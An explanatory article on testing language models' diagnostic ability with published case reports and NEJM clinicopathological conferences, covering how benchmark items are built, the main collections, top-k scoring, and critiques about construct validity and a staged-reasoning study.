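# Testing language models with published medical cases that have one correct diagnosis

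## How a published case becomes a test question

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to write text of its own. Doctors and patients increasingly ask these models medical questions. To test how well the models diagnose, researchers need patients whose illness has already been established, and they find them in medical journals. A case report is a published account of one patient, usually one whose illness was rare, difficult or instructive, and it normally names the diagnosis that the doctors reached. Researchers can turn the report into an exam question by removing the diagnosis and everything that gives it away, then asking a model what the patient has. The published diagnosis is the answer key. The idea is older than language models. Researchers have tried diagnostic software on published cases for about half a century, according to Buckley, Conci and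 colleagues in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025).

### What clinicians do, and what they publish

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician takes a history (the present complaint, past illnesses, family and medicines), examines the patient, orders tests, and may consult a colleague. From this the clinician forms a working diagnosis, which typically starts as a differential diagnosis: a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. After each new result, the clinician rules out some conditions and moves others up the list. When one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs and symptoms, and whether one disease is enough to explain them. Treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain, once the clinician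 has reduced the doubt enough to choose well, and the patient's response is further evidence about the diagnosis.

A case report is written afterwards and puts these events in a tidier order. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* (Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman, 2026), by two editors of *Clinical Case Reports*, includes the journal's checklist for contributors: the patient's background and symptoms, the examination, a timeline, the tests, the final diagnosis and the alternatives considered, the treatment, the follow-up, and a discussion that compares the case with earlier literature. The report should be 1,000 to 3,000 words long. Many reports start from an unusual presentation, an uncommon disease or an unexpected reaction to treatment. The editors add that rarity alone does not justify publication, and that a common condition is acceptable if the case has a clear teaching point.

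The clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a kind of case report in which an expert reasons aloud about a patient's case, in front of colleagues, before hearing the confirmed diagnosis. According to the Russell Museum's *A Better Way to Teach Medicine* (2025), the physician Richard Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright began holding these conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1910, using the cases of patients who had died so that an autopsy could establish the diagnosis. Since 1923 the cases have appeared in the journal now called the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). About forty come out each year, chosen for their teaching value by an editor from the hospital's pathology service. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*, a guest physician works from only the history and preliminary test results, and a pathologist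 then presents the confirmed diagnosis and the evidence for it.

That evidence has changed. Abdulrasak (2025), who spent several years reading the series from 1990 onwards, describes in *Over 30 years of clinical reasoning* how biopsies, imaging and molecular tests on living patients replaced the autopsy, and how fixed answers became more probabilistic. The series also changed in 2002, when its editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment, in which the expert knows the diagnosis from the start. The hospital's *Proposal for NEJM CPC (Case Records of MGH)*, the form doctors use to propose cases, therefore has a box for whether the discussant knows the answer. Anyone who builds a diagnostic test from recent CPCs has to sort them first. Buckley and colleagues took the 409 published between January 2015 and February 2025 and kept the 377 that contain a section headed "Differential Diagnosis".

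### Building one item

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *MedCaseReasoning* how they turned published cases into test questions, from start to finish. The team, led from Stanford University, started with 98,994 articles dated January 2005 to April 2025 and labelled as case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They kept the 28,313 articles that contained the word "differential", a rough sign that the writers had considered alternative diagnoses.

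OpenAI's language model o4-mini then rewrote each report in three parts. The first is the vignette, the written description of the patient given to the person or model being tested. The model was instructed to find the point at which a student would have enough information to reason about the diagnosis but nothing that gave it away, to keep only facts the doctors knew before they had a working differential, and to leave out any wording that hints at the answer. The second part lists the report's reasons for or against each candidate diagnosis, with quotations. The third is the reference diagnosis, which the graders will treat as correct. The instructions allowed only the name of one disease, with no adjectives, even for a patient with two illnesses or one whose illness matters mainly for its cause or stage.

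Language models then checked the cases in two rounds. In the first, o4-mini scored the reports against criteria written by clinicians, and the team discarded those with large gaps in the case presentation, fewer than two plausible alternative diagnoses, or no stated diagnosis, leaving 19,428. In the second, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each converted case with its source article and flagged invented details, vignettes that named the answer, and vignettes with too little information to support it. Cases with even one flag were removed, leaving 14,489. From these, the team set aside 897 for the test that scored high both on how openly the report explained the reasoning behind the diagnosis and on how many separate clues a reader has to combine. The second criterion makes the test hard by design, because a report in which one finding gives away the diagnosis was unlikely to be selected.

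Physicians were involved only at the end, when four of them reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases, and judged the extracted reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. In 92%, they agreed that the reference diagnosis matched the article and that a reader could reasonably infer it from the vignette. This last figure matters most for scoring, because if it held for the 897 test cases, about 70 of them would have a reference diagnosis that didn't match the article or that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. The stricter selection of test cases may have lowered that number, but Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for them.

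A sample item printed by Wu and colleagues shows how a case can go wrong. The vignette describes a 47-year-old woman with no symptoms whose screening mammogram showed clustered calcifications in the left breast. Her mother had had breast and ovarian cancer. An ultrasound scan found a small irregular mass, and a needle biopsy showed ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts). The vignette ends with the patient choosing to have the breast removed. The reference diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer whose cells resemble those of the skin's oil glands. The reasons extracted from the article depend on how the tumour cells look under the microscope and how they take up a particular stain, but the vignette mentions neither. A model that answers "ductal carcinoma" scores zero, even though that answer fits the vignette. The second machine check should have caught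 this, since its checklist forbids a diagnosis that depends entirely on a result missing from the vignette. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some unanswerable cases remain, along with some that give the answer away.

The model receives the vignette and is asked to reason first, then state its diagnosis between two markers so that a script can find it. Another language model, the LLM judge, compares that diagnosis with the reference diagnosis and replies yes or no. *MedGuideX* (2026), a later study that reuses the 897 cases, specifies that synonyms, abbreviations and close paraphrases count as matches.

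*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to delete explicit mentions of the diagnosis and anything that happened to the patient after it, rather than cutting the story off at a chosen point. When the team checked 35 of the edited cases by hand, five still contained the name of the disease. After a second pass, in which the instruction specified the disease, a new sample of 35 contained no such mentions, though that result is still compatible with leftovers in as many as 8% of cases. CPCs need less editing because the journal already prints the presentation and the expert's discussion under separate headings. Buckley and colleagues could give the model the entire first section and take the reference diagnosis from the last section whose text contains the word "diagnosis".

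An answer key is harder to supply when a test asks for more than one disease. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a Brazilian project that tests models in Portuguese and English, takes its reference diagnosis from the published report, as is usual. For its differential-diagnosis task, the answer key is a list that a language model wrote after seeing the full case.

### The main collections

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench from 3,817 open-access reports. They used only reports published after July 2024 to lower the risk of contamination, which occurs when test cases are in a model's training data. Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench, which covers the full series of NEJM conferences.

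| Collection | Source | Size | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning (Wu and colleagues) | Open-access reports from more than 800 journals, 2005–2025 | 14,489 cases, of which 897 for testing | One diagnosis in free text |
| CUPCase (Perets and colleagues) | Reports from one BMC journal, 2012–2020 | 3,562 cases | Four options, or free text |
| MedR-Bench (Qiu and colleagues) | Open-access reports after July 2024 | 1,453 cases: 957 on diagnosis, 496 on treatment | Free text |
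| CPC-Bench (Buckley and colleagues) | NEJM CPCs, 1923–2025 | 7,102 CPCs, of which 377 for the main diagnostic task | Ranked list of ten diagnoses in free text for that task; three of the other nine tasks are multiple-choice |

A benchmark's headline size can overstate how many cases it uses for testing. CPC-Bench has ten tasks, including planning tests, finding citations and reading images, and none of them uses a CPC from before 1980. In the task closest to the traditional exercise, the model reads the presentation and lists what the patient might have. That task uses about 5% of the 7,102 CPCs. MedCaseReasoning uses about 6% of its cases for testing and offers most of the rest for training.

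### Options or free text

A multiple-choice question lists the reference diagnosis among several wrong ones, and a program grades the answer by checking a letter. A free-text question requires the model to name the diagnosis without any options, which is closer to a doctor's position and much harder to grade. Perets and colleagues tested the same cases in both formats. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right option out of four 87.9% of the time. Its free-text answers scored 0.764 on a scale of how similar they were in meaning to the reference wording. The two figures aren't comparable, because the free-text score is not the share of cases solved.

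The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong options. Perets and colleagues generated theirs with software that converted each reference diagnosis into a string of numbers representing its meaning, did the same for all 94,766 entries in the American catalogue of diagnosis codes, and found the four nearest entries. The team assumed that the nearest was the correct diagnosis under another name and used the next three as wrong options. For hypocomplementemic urticarial vasculitis, an inflammation of small blood vessels that causes hives, this produced three reasonable wrong options, all other kinds of hives. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes many skin cancers, two of the three were disorders coded to the right eye, which a model could reject without knowing much about the syndrome.

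NEJM publishes its own multiple-choice version, the Case Challenge, in which readers choose among six diagnoses before the full CPC appears. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) includes 34 of these. On average, 31.2% of readers' votes went to the correct diagnosis, compared with 16.7% expected from random guessing, so the questions are hard for the people who choose to answer them, even with the correct diagnosis listed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with its reasoning set to medium, scored 82.4%. With only 34 cases, each answer changes the score by about three percentage points.

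### Top-1 and top-k accuracy

When a model returns a ranked list, the grader notes where on the list the reference diagnosis stands. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which it stands at position k or higher:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the reference diagnosis among the first k answers) ÷ (all cases)

Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first choice. Here is an invented set of five cases, with five answers for each.

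| Case | Reference diagnosis | Model's answers, in order | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sarcoidosis | Sarcoidosis, tuberculosis, lymphoma, histoplasmosis, lung cancer | 1 |
| B | Addison's disease | Depression, Addison's disease, anaemia, coeliac disease, hypothyroidism | 2 |
| C | Adult-onset Still's disease | Lymphoma, lupus, adult-onset Still's disease, endocarditis, viral infection | 3 |
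| D | Whipple's disease | Coeliac disease, Crohn's disease, lymphoma, giardiasis, Whipple's disease | 5 |
| E | Takayasu arteritis | Endocarditis, lupus, tuberculosis, aortic dissection, syphilis | absent |

Only case A has the reference diagnosis in first place, so top-1 accuracy is 1/5, or 20%. Cases A, B and C have it among the first three, so top-3 accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Case D also has it among the first five, so top-5 accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. All three scores come from the same answers. Counting more answers per case can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a top-10 figure from one study can't be compared directly with a top-1 figure from another. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which scores five models against the reference diagnoses of CPCs, avoids this problem by reporting top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy together.

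Wu and colleagues report a similar-looking number, which they call 10-shot accuracy. They ran each model ten times on every case and counted the case as solved if any of the ten answers was right. Elsewhere in machine learning, "10-shot" usually means that the prompt contains ten worked examples. On their test, OpenAI's o3 scored 47.0% with one attempt and 64.5% with ten. The higher figure shows that the model could produce the right answer in more cases, but a doctor with ten separate replies would still have to work out which one to believe.

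Researchers disagree about how useful these scores are. Some consider hard published cases the best common benchmark available. Others object that naming the final diagnosis is too narrow a test of a clinician's work, and still others want to turn the cases into step-by-step encounters in which the model has to ask for each finding. They disagree on six questions: whether a case has one right answer, how much the written case gives away, whether free-text diagnoses can be graded reliably, whether models have already seen the cases, whether published cases resemble ordinary patients, and whether scores predict performance in real care.

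## The case for using hard published cases

Researchers who defend hard published cases as a test mostly have the CPCs in mind. Arjun Manrai at Harvard Medical School and Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center helped to build CPC-Bench. At Google, Daniel McDuff and colleagues tested a medical model on ten years of CPCs. Both groups want a shared set of cases on which anyone can compare a new model with older models and with doctors. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) argue that CPCs are a promising benchmark because researchers have long tested machines on them and can therefore see whether models are getting better or worse.

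The test needs reliable answers. Ordinary hospital records contain the doctors' conclusions, which are sometimes wrong, so a model that correctly disagreed with a record would be marked incorrect. McDuff and colleagues describe CPCs as puzzles that end in a "definitive, pathology-confirmed diagnosis". This argument for using CPCs is strongest for diseases that can be identified under the microscope or by one decisive test, and weaker for the more recent cases in which, as Abdulrasak observed, the answer is a matter of probability.

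The cases also must be hard enough for strong systems to get different scores. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases* compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 75 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 68% of them and GPT-3.5 in 48%. In one case, the patient had developed diabetes as a side effect of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that acts on the immune system. GPT-3.5 suggested only that the symptoms could be side effects of the cancer treatment, while GPT-4 answered "Pembrolizumab-induced diabetes mellitus".

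Buckley and colleagues found that later models' scores varied widely on the 377 recent CPCs in CPC-Bench. OpenAI's o3 had the correct diagnosis among its ten answers in 84% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78%, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet in 69% and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 58%. With this many cases, each figure has a margin of error of about four or five percentage points. The difference between o3 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranges for o3 and Gemini overlap slightly.

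A CPC also comes with an expert's published reasoning, which a researcher can compare with the model's, even if only by counting the diagnoses each considered. In the comparison on 75 cases, the discussants considered about 17 diagnoses per case. GPT-4 offered about 15 over four attempts and GPT-3.5 about 30, but GPT-3.5 found the correct diagnosis less often.

The last reason is continuity with earlier tests of diagnostic software. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a 1959 *Science* article in which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed complex cases as the standard for judging medical computing systems.

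### From INTERNIST-1 to reasoning models

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers at the University of Pittsburgh set out to build a program, INTERNIST-1, that covered the whole of internal medicine. It used disease profiles that Myers and a series of medical students wrote by hand, rather than learning from text. After about 15 person-years, the profiles covered more than 500 diseases and some 3,550 findings. Each profile rated its findings from 0 to 5 for how strongly they suggest the disease, and from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease have them. Each finding also had a third rating, the same for every disease, for how much it needs explaining.

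The program converted these ratings into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin had a strength of 2, worth 10 points. Mallory bodies, a kind of protein clump in liver cells, had a strength of 3, worth 20. Fever had a frequency of 4, so the diagnosis lost 15 points if the patient had no fever. The diagnosis also lost points for every finding it left unexplained. The program compared the leading disease only with rivals that accounted for the same findings, and accepted it if it was at least 90 points ahead. Otherwise it prompted the user for more findings. After accepting a disease, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient.

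Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on CPCs from 1969, none of which they had used during development. They chose CPCs because the cases were difficult and contained enough detail for a computer to analyse. Of the first 42 that year, they kept the 19 for which the program had a profile of every major diagnosis. Those 19 patients had a total of 43 major diagnoses, so a case could have several correct answers. A diagnosis counted if the program or the doctor stated it outright or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

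By this rule INTERNIST-1 made 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the hospital's clinicians made 28 (65%) and the expert discussants made 35 (81%). The program also made 11 wrong diagnoses, and the clinicians and the discussants made 13 each. The choice of cases favoured the program, since Miller and colleagues estimated that its profiles covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, while doctors at the hospital had to deal with the rest as well.

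A large language model has no fixed list of diseases, so researchers no longer had to drop the cases that fell outside it. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patients in a set of CPCs. The set contained 70 cases, according to the trade magazine OR Manager. GPT-4's first diagnosis matched the published one in 27 cases (39%), and its list of possible diagnoses included the published one in 45 (64%).

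McDuff and colleagues then tested whether a model could help doctors with the same kind of case. Their model, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions, conversations and notes. They recruited 20 American specialists in internal medicine, with a median of nine years' experience, and used 302 CPCs from 2013 to 2023. Two doctors worked on each case, and each first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and reference works, while the other used AMIE and could consult the same resources. One of 19 other specialists scored the lists for each case after reading the full report. The scorers weren't told who or what had produced each list.

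| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Help from AMIE and help from a search engine differed by about seven points in the right-hand column and by less than one point in the other. AMIE added diagnoses that the doctors had missed, but doctors using it were barely more likely to put the correct one first than doctors using a search engine. Doctors using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone. McDuff and colleagues suggest that some doctors stuck with the diagnoses on their first list, and that some misled the model with their follow-up questions.

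The doctors' unaided lists had a median of six entries. McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the doctor's, and its accuracy stayed at about 59%, so longer lists don't explain why it beat the doctors. The doctors also had more information, because they could see the scans and tables while AMIE received only the main text. They were generalists, and only 159 of the 302 cases belonged to internal medicine, but this made little difference. Their unaided top-10 accuracy on those 159 cases was 34.6%, almost the same as overall.

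Brodeur and colleagues then tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on all 143 diagnostic CPCs from 2021 to September 2024. Two physicians graded its lists of possible diagnoses. According to the 2024 preprint, the correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and in first place in 52%. When asked which tests to order next, the model chose correctly in 87.5% of cases. The study included five other experiments, one of which used the records of emergency patients. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the study appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026. By then o1-preview was already obsolete, as the news article *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* points out, so its scores are now of historical interest.

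The most useful comparison in this record uses the 70 cases that GPT-4 had already attempted. On these, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Both models were tested on the same cases, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. GPT-4's score is higher than the 64% OR Manager reports for the same cases because Brodeur and colleagues counted very close diagnoses as correct, which added six cases to GPT-4's total.

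Most of the other scores are harder to compare. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 29% of its cases and GPT-4 in 39%, but when McDuff and colleagues used one automated grader to score both models' answers on the same 70 cases, GPT-4's lead on first answers was small enough to be due to chance, and AMIE was ahead on longer lists. INTERNIST-1's 58% is even less comparable because it is a share of diagnoses, not cases. Researchers have used the same series of cases since 1982, but they have changed the selection, the graders and the definition of success nearly every time, and all three must stay fixed for scores to be comparable.

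### What the defenders concede

Researchers who use these cases openly acknowledge their limits. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1982 that researchers should not use CPCs to validate a program for clinical use. McDuff and colleagues call the cases "diagnostic puzzles" with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, and note that nobody has such a complete and coherent account when a patient first arrives. They add that performance on CPCs "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence" in a doctor's work.

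Buckley and colleagues similarly concede that careless use of the scores can exaggerate how well a model would diagnose in practice. The patients are real, but the hospital curates the cases for teaching and includes a lot of information in them. They also object that most tests of AI have assessed only whether the final diagnosis was right, not the argument a discussant has to make for it.

None of these researchers concludes that the field should stop using the cases. McDuff and colleagues still consider them a good way to compare models on difficult problems. Brodeur and colleagues say that models have now met the challenge Ledley and Lusted set, so the next step is trials in patient care. Buckley and colleagues kept the CPCs and added more tasks.

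### CPC-Bench

CPC-Bench has ten tasks, with 47,648 questions in total. Two are variations on the main diagnostic task, one supplying the presentation in stages and the other leaving out normal findings. In four others, the model has to choose the next test, find the source of a medical claim, answer multiple-choice questions about a case, or give the evidence for and against each diagnosis on its list. The remaining three use images: questions about the figures in CPCs, diagnosis from figures and tables alone, and the Image Challenge, a separate NEJM quiz. Much of the total comes from multiple-choice questions written by o4-mini, including 18,600 about case texts alone. Two physicians reviewed 50 of those 18,600 and judged one invalid.

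The task on evidence makes direct use of the discussant's argument. A language model breaks the expert's printed discussion into small items, each consisting of a diagnosis, a finding, and whether the finding counts for or against it. The tested model produces items of the same kind, and another language model looks for matches. Two scores follow:

recall = matching items ÷ all items in the expert's discussion

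precision = matching items ÷ all items in the model's answer

Suppose the expert's discussion contains 20 items, the model's answer contains 30, and 12 match. Recall is then 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/30, or 40%. If the model makes a sound argument that the expert didn't make, its precision falls, so the task rewards agreement with one doctor.

In the September 2025 version of the study, o3 had the best results on the main task. It put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of the 377 cases and among its ten answers in 84%. Buckley and colleagues compare this with 24% and 45% for 20 physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study. Those physicians could use search and worked on a different but overlapping set of CPCs. Specialists graded their answers, whereas GPT-4.1 graded o3's. The gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it. But the physicians were generalists,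 and Buckley and colleagues give no comparable score for the expert discussants of the 377 cases. In 1982, the expert discussants did considerably better than the hospital's own clinicians.

The other tasks produced a much more uneven picture of the same model:

| Task | o3's score |
|---|---|
| Choosing an appropriate next test | 98% |
| Multiple-choice questions about a case | 88% |
| Image Challenge, all questions | 82% |
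| Image Challenge, questions with only an image | 67% |
| Diagnosis from figures and tables alone, top ten | 40% |
| Recalling the source of a claim, top ten | 32% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which trailed o3 on diagnosis, recalled the right source for 49% of the claims. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models, but the results support the decision to add tasks. A single accuracy score for the final diagnosis would not have shown o3's trouble with images or that the ranking of models depends on the task. The results also show that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Claude 4.0 Sonnet scored 94% on choosing the next test, only four points behind o3, but trailed it by 15 points on the main diagnostic task.

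### CaBot against the original discussants

Buckley and colleagues built Dr. CaBot to test a model's diagnostic reasoning as well as its final diagnosis. The system, named after Richard Cabot, uses o3 to write a discussion in the style of a CPC expert. Given a new presentation, it finds the two most similar earlier cases and takes only the experts' discussions from them, as examples of style. It can then search about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading medical journals, up to 25 times, before writing a discussion with citations. It can also produce a slide presentation with narration that includes filler words such as "uh" and "um".

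Five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in training, read pairs of written discussions of the same case, one by CaBot and one printed in NEJM, and had to pick out the AI's. The team used 27 CPCs from 2023 onwards, excluding any in which the discussant already knew the diagnosis, had made figures to support it or had used information missing from the presentation. The physicians chose correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%).

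Guessing would have given about 31 correct answers. A score this far below half suggests that the physicians noticed a difference between the texts and usually took CaBot's for the human's. But the evidence is weaker than 62 trials would suggest, because each reading of a pair counted as two trials. A physician who mislabelled one text automatically mislabelled the other, so there were really 31 judgements, of which eight were right.

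For 22 of the cases, the physicians also rated both discussions from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, citation quality and how engaging a learner would find them. CaBot scored higher on these measures. Presentation may explain part of this, because the team had repeatedly adjusted CaBot after feedback from physicians, telling it to avoid bullet points and closing summaries to match the published format. The raters were also general internists and trainees, while the discussant is an expert writing for colleagues. The raters could judge whether an argument was clear and well supported, but were less able to spot a subtle mistake about a rare disease.

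## The case that naming the final diagnosis is too narrow a test

By the time a model reads a CPC, doctors have already done most of the work that led to the diagnosis, and the model only has to name the disease. Critics of the format accept that this is hard and that some models do it better than others, but they object to what people infer from the score. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical AI researchers use test scores to support bold claims, such as that a model reasons like a physician.

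### Construct validity

The critics borrow their main idea, construct validity, from psychology. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955. It means the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait that its users claim it measures. For example, nobody can measure depression directly, so psychologists have to show that the answers to a questionnaire track the condition.

When psychologists evaluate a test, they check whether its scores predict something outside the test, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. They also check whether the questions cover the whole subject. One study found that the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, properly covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation altogether. Finally, they check whether people's scores differ because of the trait being measured or because of something else.

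As tests of clinical reasoning, tests built from case reports have poor coverage because every item asks for a final diagnosis. Memory of the published case or a hint left in the vignette could also raise the scores. Some evidence does support the format. When Wu and colleagues ran the same models on 302 CPCs, the results were close to those on MedCaseReasoning. With ten attempts per case, o3 solved 62.3% of the CPCs, about two points below its score on MedCaseReasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 43.7%, about four points below. The two collections therefore seem to measure much the same ability, but their agreement can't show that this ability is clinical reasoning, because both ask only for a final diagnosis.

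Alaa and colleagues tested whether scores on a medical exam predict accuracy on real records. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on American licensing exams, and matched each one to ten hospital notes in which a doctor had recorded the same diagnosis or drug. If MedQA measures usable knowledge, a model that gets a question right should usually get the matching patients right too. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. On patients matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored 29%, so a right answer on the exam hardly predicted its accuracy on the matching patients. Meta's Llama 3 came sixth of seven models on the exam and first on the records.

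The experiment is limited because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and because two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. MedQA also isn't a collection of case reports, so these figures can't be applied to CPCs. They still show that a ranking on a popular medical test can fail to hold on hospital records, and that researchers can check for this. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

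### What one diagnosis can reveal

The claim that a test misses most of clinical reasoning depends on what clinical reasoning includes, and medical educators have never agreed on a definition. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, propose a working definition with six overlapping parts, which they call provisional. The right-hand column below applies their list to a test that scores only the final diagnosis.

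| Part of clinical reasoning | What it involves | What a correct diagnosis shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem representation | Condensing the findings into a statement of the problem | Little, because the writer of the vignette has already selected the findings |
| Synthesis over time | Ordering the records and noticing when a later one overrides an earlier one | Little, because the vignette usually tells the story in order |
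| Counterfactual reasoning | Knowing how the diagnosis would change if a finding were different | Nothing, unless the model also gets an altered version of the case |
| Differential and management reasoning | Weighing the alternatives and choosing tests and treatment | That the model preferred the right disease, but nothing about treatment |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Expressing as much confidence as the evidence warrants | Nothing, unless the model also states its confidence |
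| Faithfulness | Giving the reasons that really produced the answer | Nothing |

A ranked list of ten diagnoses gives more information than a single name, but top-k accuracy only checks whether the correct diagnosis is among the first k. A model gets the same credit whether the other nine entries are sensible alternatives or absurd ones, and it loses nothing by leaving out a dangerous condition that a doctor would need to exclude.

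Other tests suggest that these gaps matter. In a script concordance test, the person or model receives a new finding and rates how far it should shift belief in a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Examiners then compare the rating with those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues describe a study of ten models on 750 such items. The models scored much lower than they do on ordinary multiple-choice exams, and they chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely. A model that does this could still do well on CPCs, where the evidence usually points strongly to one disease by the end.

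Jiang and colleagues also describe a test with five difficult scenarios, in which clinicians weighted each checklist item by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of the items critical to safety. Missing those items would not affect a score for naming the disease, though five scenarios are too few to support general conclusions about medicine.

### A test in stages

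The critics' most widely reported evidence comes from Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study led from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with online teaching cases. Unlike case reports, these are textbook cases that experts wrote for students.

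The questions came in stages. A model first received the patient's history and examination findings, then test results as the case went on, with the whole conversation kept in its context. A model that failed one stage still received the information for the next. Each question had a list of options, and the model had to select all that applied. Rao and colleagues sorted the questions into five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous. Each model went through every vignette three times, and the 16,254 responses work out to about nine questions per vignette. Medical students graded the responses against the manual's answers, one student per response.

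Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90% for every model. Rao and colleagues thought that such an average could hide a weak domain, so they devised a second measure, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted each model's accuracy in the five domains along five axes radiating from a centre, joined the points to make a polygon, and divided its area by the area for a model with 100% everywhere. The polygon consists of five triangles, and the area of each depends on the product of two neighbouring accuracies. If a to e are the accuracies in order around the plot, and the axes are evenly spaced, then:

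PrIME-LLM score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4, though one passage in the results lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as the lowest scorer instead. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning averaged 76% and the others 67%, although Rao and colleagues left the optional reasoning settings off. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

If a model has the same accuracy in all five domains, its PrIME-LLM score is that accuracy squared, so a score of 64% means the model got 80% of the questions right rather than 64%. Squaring also spreads out the models' scores, which accounts for most of the wider range that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of their measure. Uneven performance lowers the score only slightly. A model with 85% in every domain would score 72%. A model with 50% on differentials and 93.75% in the other four domains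 also averages 85%, and it would score 71%. The measure ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each domain are therefore more useful than the combined score.

### When a differential counted as failed

Mass General Brigham announced in its press release for the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Marc Succi, who led the research, told TechTarget that differentials are "the most important part of medicine".

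The 80% failure rate depends heavily on how Rao and colleagues counted. They counted any response that didn't receive full credit as a failure, and full credit required including every correct option and no incorrect one. If six conditions belong on the list, a model that names five of them and nothing else fails, as does a model that names none.

The accuracy figures, by contrast, must include partial credit. More than 80% of the differential answers counted as failures, so if those answers had earned nothing, accuracy on differentials would have been below 20%. Yet in Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis, it was only about 8 percentage points lower than accuracy on questions about tests, and about 21 points lower than accuracy on final diagnoses. According to Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a newsletter article on the study, accuracy on differentials was around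 75%.

Marking a question as failed when a model misjudges any option can magnify differences in accuracy. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the rest. It gets all six right 18% of the time (0.75⁶), so it fails 82% of the questions. A model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time fails 26%. A 20-point gap in accuracy becomes a 56-point gap in failures. Real errors aren't independent and the number of options varies, but this rule always penalizes long lists more than short ones, and differential diagnoses are lists.

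The rule also affects final diagnoses. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) gives their failure rate as below 40%, far from the 10% or less that the press release seems to imply. The press release probably took its 90% from the count with partial credit and its 80% from the count without. On a single scale, the contrast between the two stages would have looked much smaller.

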